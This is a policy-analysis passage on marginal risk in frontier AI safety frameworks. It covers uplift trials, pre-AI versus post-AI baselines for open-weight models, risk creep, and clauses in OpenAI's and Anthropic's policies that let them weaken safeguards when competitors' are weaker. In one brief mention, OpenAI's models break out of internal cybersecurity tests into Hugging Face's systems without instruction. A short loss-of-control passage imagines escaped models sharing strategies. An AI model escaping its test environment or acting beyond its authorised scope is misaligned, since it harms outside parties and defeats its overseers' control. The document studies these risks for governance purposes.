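The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might be Critical, and it halted part of the work, pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported later that month that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned training run of that kind on hold.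 OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, now that its models were approaching the levels it had imagined years earlier.

### Trials take months and releases take weeks

Most companies can't wait for a large trial before each release, so the METR author wants twice-yearly trials to check the quick tests. If a trial found that a model with a certain quick-test score gave little uplift in the laboratory, a company could use that score to judge its next model. OpenAI's framework similarly combines quick tests for frequent releases with "periodic deeper dives" to check them.

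Even regular trials would provide old evidence. Active Site's paper appeared about eight months after its trial began. If every trial took that long and a new one started every six months, the latest published result would always be about models that were 8 to 14 months old. The METR author also suggests a continuous trial that would recruit new participants as new models came out. Once a laboratory and its staff are in place, adding another model costs relatively little.

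The proposal works only if a company can reverse a release decision and the extra risk before the next trial is tolerable. In the invented example, six months without safeguards would add 25 expected deaths through the trained teams and 0.05 through the untrained individuals. Whether the wait is acceptable therefore depends on the same guesses as the threshold. A company can never fully reverse a release, because it can change its filters but can't take back instructions that someone has already saved.

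The METR author advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows the need for them. The filters that block help with weapons probably took teams of engineers months to develop. A company that started only after a bad result would have to delay its next model or release it without safeguards.

### Too early or too late

Safeguards that come too early block legitimate work. Suppose a filter catches 99% of dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. If 10 out of 10 million biology questions are dangerous, the filter would block nearly all the dangerous ones and about 100,000 harmless ones. Some of those harmless questions would come from people working on vaccines or treatments, and blocking them will do more harm as models become more useful to scientists.

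Safeguards that come too late could contribute to an attack. A developer that wants to minimise the expected cost should apply them when

*chance that the model is dangerous > cost of acting too early ÷ (cost of acting too early + cost of acting too late)*

If acting too late does 100 times as much harm as acting too early, safeguards are worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds about 1%. If it does only four times as much harm, the chance must exceed 20%. The first ratio seems more realistic for a model that might help someone start a pandemic, which supports adding safeguards before there is proof of danger. The case for acting that early is weaker when the possible attacks would do less damage.

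The burden that early safeguards place on users also depends on how much they block. In 2025 Anthropic designed its filters to stop extended help with making weapons, not to hide single facts that anyone can look up. The filters on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, are much broader. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi complained that a "sometimes comically" wide range of biology questions sends users to an older model. An answer from an older model is still better than a refusal, and Anthropic can exempt trusted users from its filters. Both measures reduce the burden, though a student or a scientist at a small laboratory may find it hard to qualify for an exemption.

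A developer that applies safeguards as a precaution should say what result would lead it to remove them. Anthropic's announcement about Opus 4 did not include such a result. Without one, a precaution is likely to become permanent even if the original worry proves mistaken, because each new model is more capable and therefore harder to judge safe.

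## Should the baseline include AI models that are already available?

A new model may add almost nothing to what people can already do with other models, even if they can do far more with it than they could in 2023. Including existing models in the baseline shows what one more release would change, while leaving them out shows how far total risk has risen. Both measures are useful, but developers don't always say which one they are using.

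The debate began with open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, alter it and run it on their own computers. A closed model stays on its developer's servers.

### Six steps for judging an open model

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defined the marginal risk of open models as the harm from deliberate misuse that these models add beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. The definition was meant to explain why researchers kept reaching opposite conclusions. For example, an open language model can give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but people can also find such information on the internet.

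They propose six steps for analysing any kind of misuse:

1. **Threat:** say who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. **Existing risk:** estimate how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. **Existing defences:** describe what already limits the harm, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk:** show that open models add harm that the existing defences would not stop. A filter may catch a fraudulent email whether a person or a model wrote it.
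5. **Ease of defence:** consider how people could respond to the new risk, including with AI.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions:** state what the conclusion depends on.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, against these steps and found six incomplete. The studies of phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons had no evidence for the fourth step. These studies could not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though that did not make them wrong.

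Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases. The first was software that finds security flaws automatically. They judged the marginal risk to be low because attackers already had such tools, defenders could use the same models to find and repair flaws first, and nobody had shown that criminals were succeeding with open models.

The second was fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made these possible for years, but people could now adapt an open image model to depict a specific person, and others with no skill could then use the adapted version. Many of these models run on a phone or a laptop. Victims had already come forward. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable and, since nobody could remove the models from circulation, suggested acting against the adapted versions and the websites that spread the images.

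The first conclusion depended on the assumption that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. That was reasonable in February 2024, but it is much less safe now that OpenAI has been unable to rule out that Astra, a closed model, can break into well-defended systems by itself. Anyone who wanted to publish the weights of a similar model would have to redo the analysis.

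The framework is also not enough on its own to decide whether to release a model. It has no method for weighing benefits against risks, and it covers only dangers that somebody has already thought of.

### How governments used the idea

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, received 332 public comments and published its conclusions in July 2024. The commenters, who included Meta, Microsoft and civil society groups, generally supported a marginal-risk approach.

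NTIA counted a risk from open models as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from closed models, the risk from older technology and less capable AI, and the risk from open models already in circulation. If an attacker would succeed 2% of the time with a search engine, 4% with the best existing open model, 5% with a closed model and 6% with a new open model, only the one-percentage-point increase over the closed model would count as marginal.

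The third condition changes the baseline over time, because every open release becomes part of the comparison for the next one. NTIA included it because a government can still prevent a future release but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The agency added that the existence of equally unsafe systems "does not mean that it is wise to distribute an unsafe open model."

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024) concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting such models or to rule out ever restricting them. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. But most research uses models that are already public, so the evidence for restricting a model might become available only after its release.

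The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), a review by a large group of experts, found "high-level consensus" that analysts should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) observes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models.

American policy now treats open models more leniently than closed ones in at least one respect. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the resulting voluntary scheme would exempt open models. According to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), the scheme covers closed American models with the most advanced abilities in cybersecurity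 and hacking, although the government might later review an open model that made a sudden advance.

The exemption is easiest to defend if open models always trail closed ones, because an open release would then have only abilities that the government had already tested. But an open model could be more dangerous than a closed one with the same abilities, because users can remove its safeguards, whereas the developer controls a closed model's filters and monitoring.

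### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

The August 2025 release of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's first large open-weight model in years, shows how much the baseline matters. Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on troubleshooting and practical laboratory knowledge that could matter for biological weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI scored about the same. The best models on the test, some of them open, came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

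The model gpt-oss-120b added very little to what other open models offered that month, but if no such models had existed, it would have given anyone with suitable hardware a source of near-expert answers. The uplift trials showed that good answers don't guarantee success in a laboratory, but reports using these two baselines would still be very different.

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) call a baseline that includes other AI models "post-AI" and one that excludes them "pre-AI". They reviewed developers' safety frameworks and found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

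Companies defined the baseline differently in mid-2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's summary of their wording. Microsoft compared its models with currently available tools, including open-weight models. Meta looked for "net new" outcomes that existing tools, including other companies' frontier models, could not produce. Amazon's baseline was "other publicly available research or existing tools", which might or might not include a rival's chatbot. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it assessed a model's risk before safeguards.

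Anthropic's current policy still refers to 2023, but only as an example and only for its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. A footnote suggests imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023 to judge whether a team would otherwise need a leading specialist. Those models included GPT-4, so this baseline is somewhat higher than one with no modern AI.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a choice between a fixed historical standard and a moving one. A fixed standard is clear and consistent, but it could put a careful developer at a disadvantage, and it doesn't reflect changes in the world unrelated to AI. A moving standard adapts to such changes, but one irresponsible release can lower the standard for everyone. Many small increases in risk can also add up to a large one, which the Forum calls "risk creep".

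### How small increases add up

Suppose ten models come out in turn, and each raises the risk of some harm by 5% from its level just before the release. After *n* releases, the risk is 1.05ⁿ times the original.

| Releases so far | Increase from the latest release | Increase since the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 5% | 22% |
| 5 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 5% | 63% |

If each release raises the risk by 5% over the one before, every developer can truthfully report a 5% increase, although by the tenth release the risk has risen by 63%. A 25% limit would stop the fifth release if it were measured from the original baseline, but would stop none of them if it were measured from the previous release. Medical devices can drift in the same way when each one only has to match its predecessor.

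Each release also adds more harm than the one before. If the harm began at 100 deaths a year, the first release would add five deaths a year and the tenth almost eight.

Smaller increases can have the same effect if there are more of them. Six developers that each released three models a year would release 18 in total. If each model raised the risk by 1%, the total risk would rise by 20% in one year and 71% in three.

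These examples are only illustrative. An attacker who always uses the most helpful model gains little from a new one that is less capable, and many releases may therefore add almost no risk. Better defences could also reduce the total risk. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that the increases in risk from successive open releases can compound even if each one seems acceptable.

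Small steps are also much harder to measure than the total. Suppose 20% of volunteers complete a test task under the original baseline, and each release raises that rate by a relative 5%. A trial would need about 26,000 people in each group to detect the first rise, from 20% to 21%, according to the sample-size formula for uplift trials. After ten releases the rate would be almost 33%, and detecting the difference from the original 20% would take only about 190 people in each group. A developer that tests each model only against the previous one could therefore find no significant increase ten times in a row, while a modest trial against the original baseline would reveal a large one.

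Outsiders couldn't reliably calculate the total by multiplying the published results either. If each of the ten comparisons had an independent error of about 10%, the product would typically be wrong by a factor of almost 1.4, so the true increase could easily be 20% or 120% rather than 63%.

### Splitting one release into several

A developer can get past any per-release limit by releasing a model in smaller steps. Suppose each release may raise the risk by at most 10% over what is already available, and a company has a model that would raise it by 60%. The company can't release that model directly, but it could first publish a weaker version that raises the risk by 9.9%, then a slightly better one that adds another 9.9% to the new level, and so on. The fifth release would be the original model, and every release would have stayed within the limit.

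The number of steps needed is at least

*log(1 + total increase) ÷ log(1 + limit per release)*

which is 4.9 here, so the company needs five. A stricter limit only requires more steps. With a limit of 1%, the company would need 48, which might be too slow to be worthwhile, but frequent small updates are already normal for software.

This can happen without the company trying to cheat, because developers have good reasons to release improvements as soon as they are ready. NTIA also notes that a staged release can give researchers time to notice problems before access widens. Staging works best if the developer can reverse a release, but a company that discovers a problem after its third open release can't withdraw any of the three.

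*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers retest the affected parts of a model after any material change to its training data, its architecture, its ability to use tools or how they release it. That would prevent a company from relying on an old test after a series of updates. But the company could still split a large increase across several releases if each new test used the latest version as its baseline. A limit measured from a fixed baseline would prevent this. If that limit were 25%, the company in the example would have to stop before its third release, which would bring the total increase to 33%.

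A rule could instead compare each model with those available a year earlier, so a developer would gain nothing by splitting a release into smaller steps within the year. But the developer could still spread the steps over several years. If risk rose by the full 25% every year, it would triple in five years.

### The best case for a moving baseline

A restriction that doesn't reduce risk has drawbacks and no benefit. Suppose existing open models have already raised a risk from 100 expected deaths a year to 163, and a regulator then sets a fixed limit of 125. A university wants to publish a model that is no more capable than those models and no easier to misuse. The limit prevents it from publishing, but the expected number of deaths is 163 a year either way.

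Meanwhile, people lose the benefits the new model would have offered. Kapoor and colleagues point out that hospitals and banks can run an open model without sending confidential data to another company. Researchers can examine its internal workings. They can also repeat each other's experiments, which is difficult with closed models because developers regularly retire them. Another open model may also reduce the dominance of a few large companies.

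A fixed limit also becomes less informative once the world has passed it. Every capable new model fails, so the regulator can't use the limit to tell a harmless copy from a model that would add another 50 deaths. A post-AI baseline separates the two, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* uses it for this purpose. Open models that exceed the best closed ones would face the most intensive testing, with outside audits and continued monitoring, while those that only match them would get standard tests.

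### When a similar model still adds risk

This argument holds only if the new release changes nothing, and equal scores on a capability test don't establish that. A model that is easier to use may reach more attackers. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out a crime, and each has a 2% chance of success without a model and a 3% chance with one. An existing open model needs expensive servers, so only 40 of them can use it. A new model gives exactly the same help but runs on a laptop, so 400 can. Expected successes rise 18%, from 20.4 to 24, even though a trial comparing the two models would show no difference.

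Fake sexual images are a real example. Skilled Photoshop users could already make them, but the harm grew when people without those skills could make them too.

Williams and colleagues describe other ways a similar model can add risk. Attackers may not know that an existing model could help them until a better-known company releases a similar one. They may also combine two models with different strengths and achieve more than they could with either alone.

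Mistakes about risk are also harder to correct after an open release. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). No company could do that with weights that people have downloaded. If a developer wrongly concluded that a model added no risk and found its mistake three months later, it could switch off a closed model at once, but attackers might keep using an open one for three years. A developer should therefore have stronger evidence that a model adds no risk before releasing it openly.

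Timing also matters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research that puts open models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. An open model that closed this gap would seem to add no risk when compared with the closed models, but it would give people the same abilities without safeguards months earlier than they would otherwise get them. Defenders could have used those months to repair software or improve how DNA orders are screened. The value of this delay is uncertain, and the same paper says it remains unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

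Some critics reject the comparison with existing models altogether. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* calls it "yet another excuse to keep building dangerous AI systems" and offers the analogy of a careless virus laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. But a correct calculation of marginal risk would not excuse the laboratory, however many others were equally careless. Each laboratory can leak on its own, so this one adds nearly its full 1% a month, or about 11% a year. Existing models reduce a new model's marginal risk only when they can substitute for it, as when an attacker needs only one capable model and already has one.

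### Reporting against both baselines

A developer could avoid much of this dispute by publishing both comparisons. Suppose a new model leaves the risk 60% higher than with the technology of 2023, but only 2% higher than with the models already available. The 2% figure suggests that blocking this model would achieve little. The 60% figure shows that the risk from AI as a whole has grown a great deal and may need a response that covers many developers. If the figures were 60% and 40%, most of the increase since 2023 would come from the new model, and the case for restricting it would be strong.

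Anthropic similarly promises in its policy to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if those models add little to the risk from other developers' models. This is useful, but it doesn't commit the company to a numerical comparison with a fixed baseline.

The fixed comparison will become harder as it gets harder to keep current AI away from control groups. If the baseline includes the models of 2023, researchers must also be able to run them. They can still run Llama 2, an open model from that year, but they depend on developers to keep old closed models available. One well-funded trial could provide a baseline for the whole industry, so companies would not each have to recruit their own control group.

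Both groups in such a trial would have today's laboratory equipment and scientific papers, so the difference between their results would show what AI had added since 2023, even though the trial would not recreate that year exactly. This partly answers the Frontier Model Forum's objection that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

Publishing two figures limits the total risk only if somebody acts on the first. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. That would be too late for open models, because the releases that raised the risk could not be undone. Governments would have to act before the total became unacceptable.

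The gap between closed and open models could give officials some warning of what open models will soon be able to do. NTIA recommended in 2024 that the government track how long open models take to match closed ones. If the gap is still 6 to 12 months, a closed model that exceeds a fixed limit today suggests that an open one may do so within a year. The White House's voluntary tests of closed models could provide this warning, but only if officials compare the results with a fixed baseline. As of mid-October, the administration had not published its framework (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), so outsiders could not check whether officials make this comparison.

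## May a developer weaken its safeguards because a competitor's are weaker?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written policies that allow for weakening safeguards when a competitor's are weaker. They reason that if a rival already offers an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, strict safeguards on their own model may burden users without making anyone safer. That can be true of deliberate misuse, since an attacker who already has the rival's model may gain nothing from a second one. It is false for accidents, because each company's accidents add to the total, and it is usually false for loss of control. A company would also struggle to prove that its rival's safeguards are weaker.

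### What the policies allow

The marginal risk section of OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company lower the safeguards it requires for a type of danger if another developer builds or releases a model at the High or Critical level for that danger without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

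These conditions prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but they set no fixed minimum for its safeguards. If the rival weakened its safeguards again, OpenAI could weaken its own again and still be slightly stricter. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

In ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's internal advisers also consider, among other factors, the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce publicly when this factor affects the decision.

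OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level before the update. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* promised that the company "will evolve" the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model Critical under the existing framework. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was still working on a framework for its new training practices. OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten framework by early December, so the 2025 clause presumably still applies.

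Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that at least four other companies also took account of rivals' models in some way. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether others adopted them. It removed that line in September, but it can still lower its security requirements for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

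#### Anthropic's changing promises

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had a much narrower exception. The company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments. One example was a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it used the exception, it would acknowledge the overall danger and urge the US government to regulate.

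Anthropic had previously promised strong safeguards for future models but kept the right to lower them. In version 3 of the policy, published in February 2026, it promises a more modest set whatever its rivals do, and recommends the stronger ones to the whole industry. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place. But it dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risk at an acceptable level, and stopped promising to protect future models against theft by state-backed attackers.

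Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests were often inconclusive, which made it hard to persuade others to act, and governments had moved slowly. One company might also be unable to achieve the most demanding safeguards alone. In the policy itself, Anthropic adds that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic noted that this situation had not yet arisen.

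Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, think Anthropic had two other options. It could have kept its promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. Or it could have kept the promise and later relied on the exception, which would have given it a reason to describe its added risk as small even when it was not. They prefer the open change to either option. But they also argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments. If a company admits in a report that risk is unacceptably high but carries on anyway, the report will attract less attention.

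#### The rules for relying on marginal risk

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, includes rules for arguments based on marginal risk. They apply if Anthropic concludes that the industry's AI systems pose a high absolute risk, but justifies going ahead partly because other developers' systems would pose risks anyway. In its Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months, the company must then:

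- compare its models and safeguards with those of its competitors
- explain how the comparison affected its assessment
- describe any benefits of continuing
- list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve these reports. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must also approve the report.

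These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use the argument quietly. But the company itself judges whether absolute risk is high and whether the comparison played a major role. The rules also don't limit the risk that the board and the trust may accept. Outside review is required only if the trust requests it, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information.

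Anthropic has also made promises that depend on what its competitors do. The first two in the table concern "highly capable" models, which could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
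| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall safety, and delay as needed until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when the temptation to weaken safeguards is strongest. One such competitor releases Anthropic from the second promise, even if all the others are careful. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations, but does not commit to doing so.

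### What a company would have to prove

According to Williams and colleagues, a developer that wants to weaken its safeguards must show that a competitor's model has passed the relevant capability threshold, that the competitor has no equivalent safeguards, and that total risk would not meaningfully increase as a result.

The first claim is hard to establish because developers are often unsure whether their own models have passed a threshold, as Anthropic was with Claude Opus 4. They know even less about a rival's model. They can read its published test results, but the rival may have used different tests or exaggerated the model's abilities. Companies have occasionally tested each other's models, which helps, but the frameworks don't explain how a company would gather the evidence it needs.

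Safeguards are even harder to compare. A competitor may keep some secret for security reasons, and outsiders can't detect them all by using the model. Two companies may also get equally good protection from different techniques. Developers seem to have no rigorous way to measure how well their own safeguards work, let alone anyone else's.

A company may weaken its safeguards without good reason if it overestimates what a competitor's model can do or underestimates how well the competitor protects it. Commercial pressure makes both mistakes more tempting. If a company had an 80% chance of being right about each of the three claims, and its errors were independent, it would have only a 51% chance of being right about all three.

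Regulators in most industries would not accept this kind of argument. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company winning permission to lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They see a partial precedent in virus research, where one more laboratory working with a familiar virus may seem to add little risk. But those laboratories work under strict outside supervision, so none can decide for itself that its precautions no longer matter.

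### When would total risk stay the same?

#### Misuse

The argument is most plausible for misuse. If every attacker already uses a competitor's unprotected model, removing the safeguards from an equally capable second model changes nothing. This holds only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together.

Suppose two companies offer AI models, one with safeguards and one without, and 1,000 people try to commit a crime with the help of one or the other. The attempt succeeds for 3% of those who use the unprotected model and 1% of those who use the protected one. If all 1,000 use the unprotected model, 30 succeed, whether or not the other company keeps its safeguards. But if only 400 use it, because the rest have never heard of it or prefer a product they already know, 12 of them succeed, along with 6 of the 600 who use the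 protected model. If the company with safeguards then removes them, the total rises from 18 to 30, even though its model is no more dangerous than its competitor's.

Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable, although they think switching is usually easy. They think the third is unlikely to hold. A company could reasonably rely on the argument only if it had evidence that attackers were using the competitor's model.

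#### Accidents

The number of accidents grows with the number of users, so each unsafe product adds to the total. Suppose a large company has 100 million users and its chatbot gives seriously harmful health advice to one user in a million each year. A smaller competitor has 10 million users and harms five in a million. Together they harm 150 people a year. If the large company weakens its safeguards until it harms four in a million, it is still safer per user than its competitor, but the total rises to 450.

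OpenAI's clause would not apply to this case, because it covers only dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. But accidents can happen in those areas too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models broke out of internal cybersecurity tests and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it. If another developer had been running equally unsafe tests at the time, Hugging Face would have faced two threats instead of one, so neither developer could have used the other's tests to excuse its own.

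#### Loss of control

Loss of control usually works the same way, since a second model can nearly double the risk. The combined risk could be even greater if escaped models exchange code and strategies or make each other's behaviour worse.

Adding up each developer's risk works only while the risks are small and independent. When disaster is already likely, or when every developer could make the same mistake, one developer can seem to add no risk.

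### Harm with more than one sufficient cause

In an online dispute about marginal risk, one participant argued that the world has only three to ten leading AI developers, so each one's marginal risk should be at least about a tenth of the total. A tenth of a high risk of human extinction would still hardly be acceptable. A commenter replied that a developer's marginal risk could be much smaller than a tenth of the total.

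The commenter imagined three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. Each has a 10% chance of making such an AI safe. The first developer to succeed decides what happens to the world, because a safe AI would prevent the others from building a dangerous one.

| Number of developers | Chance that someone builds it | Chance of disaster | Added by the last developer |
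|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

Two of the developers already create an 86.4% chance of disaster, and the third adds only 2.88 percentage points. All three are identical, so each can truthfully say that it adds only that much. Their three contributions sum to less than nine points, although all three stopping together would reduce the risk by 89 points. Marginal risk measures the effect of one developer acting alone, so it can't show how much an agreement between all of them would achieve.

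A shared flaw can have the same effect even when the total risk is lower. Suppose three developers use the same training method, there is a 20% chance that it is unsafe, and if it is, any one of them would cause a disaster. One developer alone would create the whole 20% risk, so each of the three could claim to add no risk given the other two.

The commenter's calculation also assumes that a third developer doesn't change how the others behave. If more competition made all three hurry, and their chance of making the AI safe fell from 10% to 5%, the chance of disaster would be 94.2%, and the third developer would have added almost eight percentage points instead of three.

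#### A careful third developer

Companies can also change their own chance of success. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers build it. To add this to the example, suppose the third developer is more careful and has a 50% chance of making its AI safe, and that its precautions don't slow it down.

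The chance of disaster with all three developers is then 76.1%, about ten percentage points lower than with the two reckless ones alone. This reduction is the best argument for a careful company to stay in the race. In this example, its presence reduces the risk if it has more than about a 19% chance of making its AI safe.

If the careful developer weakens its safeguards to match the others, the chance of disaster rises from 76.1% to 89.3%, an increase of 13 percentage points. This comparison uses the right baseline for the decision, which is the same company with its safeguards intact. The company could claim to add only 2.88 points, but only by comparing its weakened safeguards with a world in which it does not exist. A company that stays in the race because it is more careful than its rivals loses that justification if it copies them.

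#### Liability for shared harm

Lawyers have dealt with a similar problem in asbestos cases. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who has worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have become ill anyway because of the other four, so under the "but for" test, none of them caused the illness.

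Courts in some jurisdictions set this test aside and hold every owner liable. Otherwise, each owner could use the others' negligence as a defence, and the worker would get nothing. The rule also preserves each owner's incentive to take precautions. Without it, an owner who expected the others to do nothing would see no benefit in acting first, because at least four of the five mines would have to protect the worker to prevent the disease.

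The same reasoning could apply to AI companies if several of their models contributed to one injury, such as the spread of fake sexual images of a particular person. Williams and colleagues suggest that a company might be especially exposed to liability if it had introduced a safeguard and later weakened it because of a competitor. The company would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen the danger. However, they do not offer a full legal analysis, and courts do not have to extend reasoning about an asbestos mine to AI models.

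### Does restraint by one company achieve anything?

Anthropic provided a partial test in November 2026, when it delayed pretraining its next model, the first major stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. In the announcement, quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei explained that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No safety incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

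The delay probably did little to slow the arrival of dangerous AI. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect and got a median slowdown of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. On these figures, even a substantial sacrifice by one leading company barely changes when dangerous AI arrives, which seems to support the claim that lone restraint is futile.

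But Anthropic delayed only one training run and continued its other research, so the estimate does not show what would happen if a company stopped everything. A smaller measure can have a larger effect if the company repeats it. Anthropic also plans, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research that would make later models more capable. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice while AI increasingly automates AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and delay AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks.

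Gould and Bostock (2026) also studied these waiting periods in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays stay fairly short because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their results don't independently confirm Lifland's figures.

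The estimate of two to three days also leaves out the main purpose of the delay. If six weeks of security work reduced the chance of someone stealing the new model's weights from 3% to 2% (invented figures), that would be a benefit even if no one else slowed down. The same is true of work that makes the model less likely to deceive its users. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

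One company's restraint may also affect what others do. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the announcement as a follow-up to Amodei's call in September for slower AI development. A company that has itself accepted a delay may be more persuasive when it asks governments to impose one on everyone. No estimate of capability timelines includes this effect, and nobody yet knows whether it will be large.

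Like Anthropic, OpenAI slowed down. It paused training for two weeks in August to respond to its own security problems, not to follow another company. But the pause shows that a leading developer can accept "great cost and delays" without waiting for its competitors to do the same.

Despite the small estimate, Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that they are serious about an international agreement. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China. Amodei has called a pause infeasible and undesirable. But both want governments to be able to block dangerous training and releases, because a rule that binds every company removes the fear of falling behind.

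One company's delay slows the industry only slightly if competitors continue, but that is a poor reason for the company to weaken its safeguards. A filter, a locked-down server or a well-tested training method protects against dangers from the company's own model. Most of that protection remains whatever competitors do, unless attackers can easily use an equally capable model without such protections.

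### What the EU code allows

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, a developer can skip some of the usual work, such as bringing in independent evaluators, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

However, the reference model must have acceptable risks, and the developer must know enough about its design, abilities and safeguards to make the comparison. The comparison is much easier with the developer's own earlier model than with a competitor's closed one. Requiring acceptable risks is also close to the opposite of a competitor clause, which lets a developer do less because a competitor's model has inadequate safeguards.

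The code is more lenient about security (protection against model theft). Williams and colleagues read its sixth commitment as allowing developers to take open models into account here. That makes sense because a thief gains little from stealing a model if anyone can download a better one for free. Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether a developer could relax its safety measures, such as filters that block dangerous questions, because a competitor's were weaker. The argument about theft does not settle this, because many people who would never steal a model could misuse one that answers them freely.

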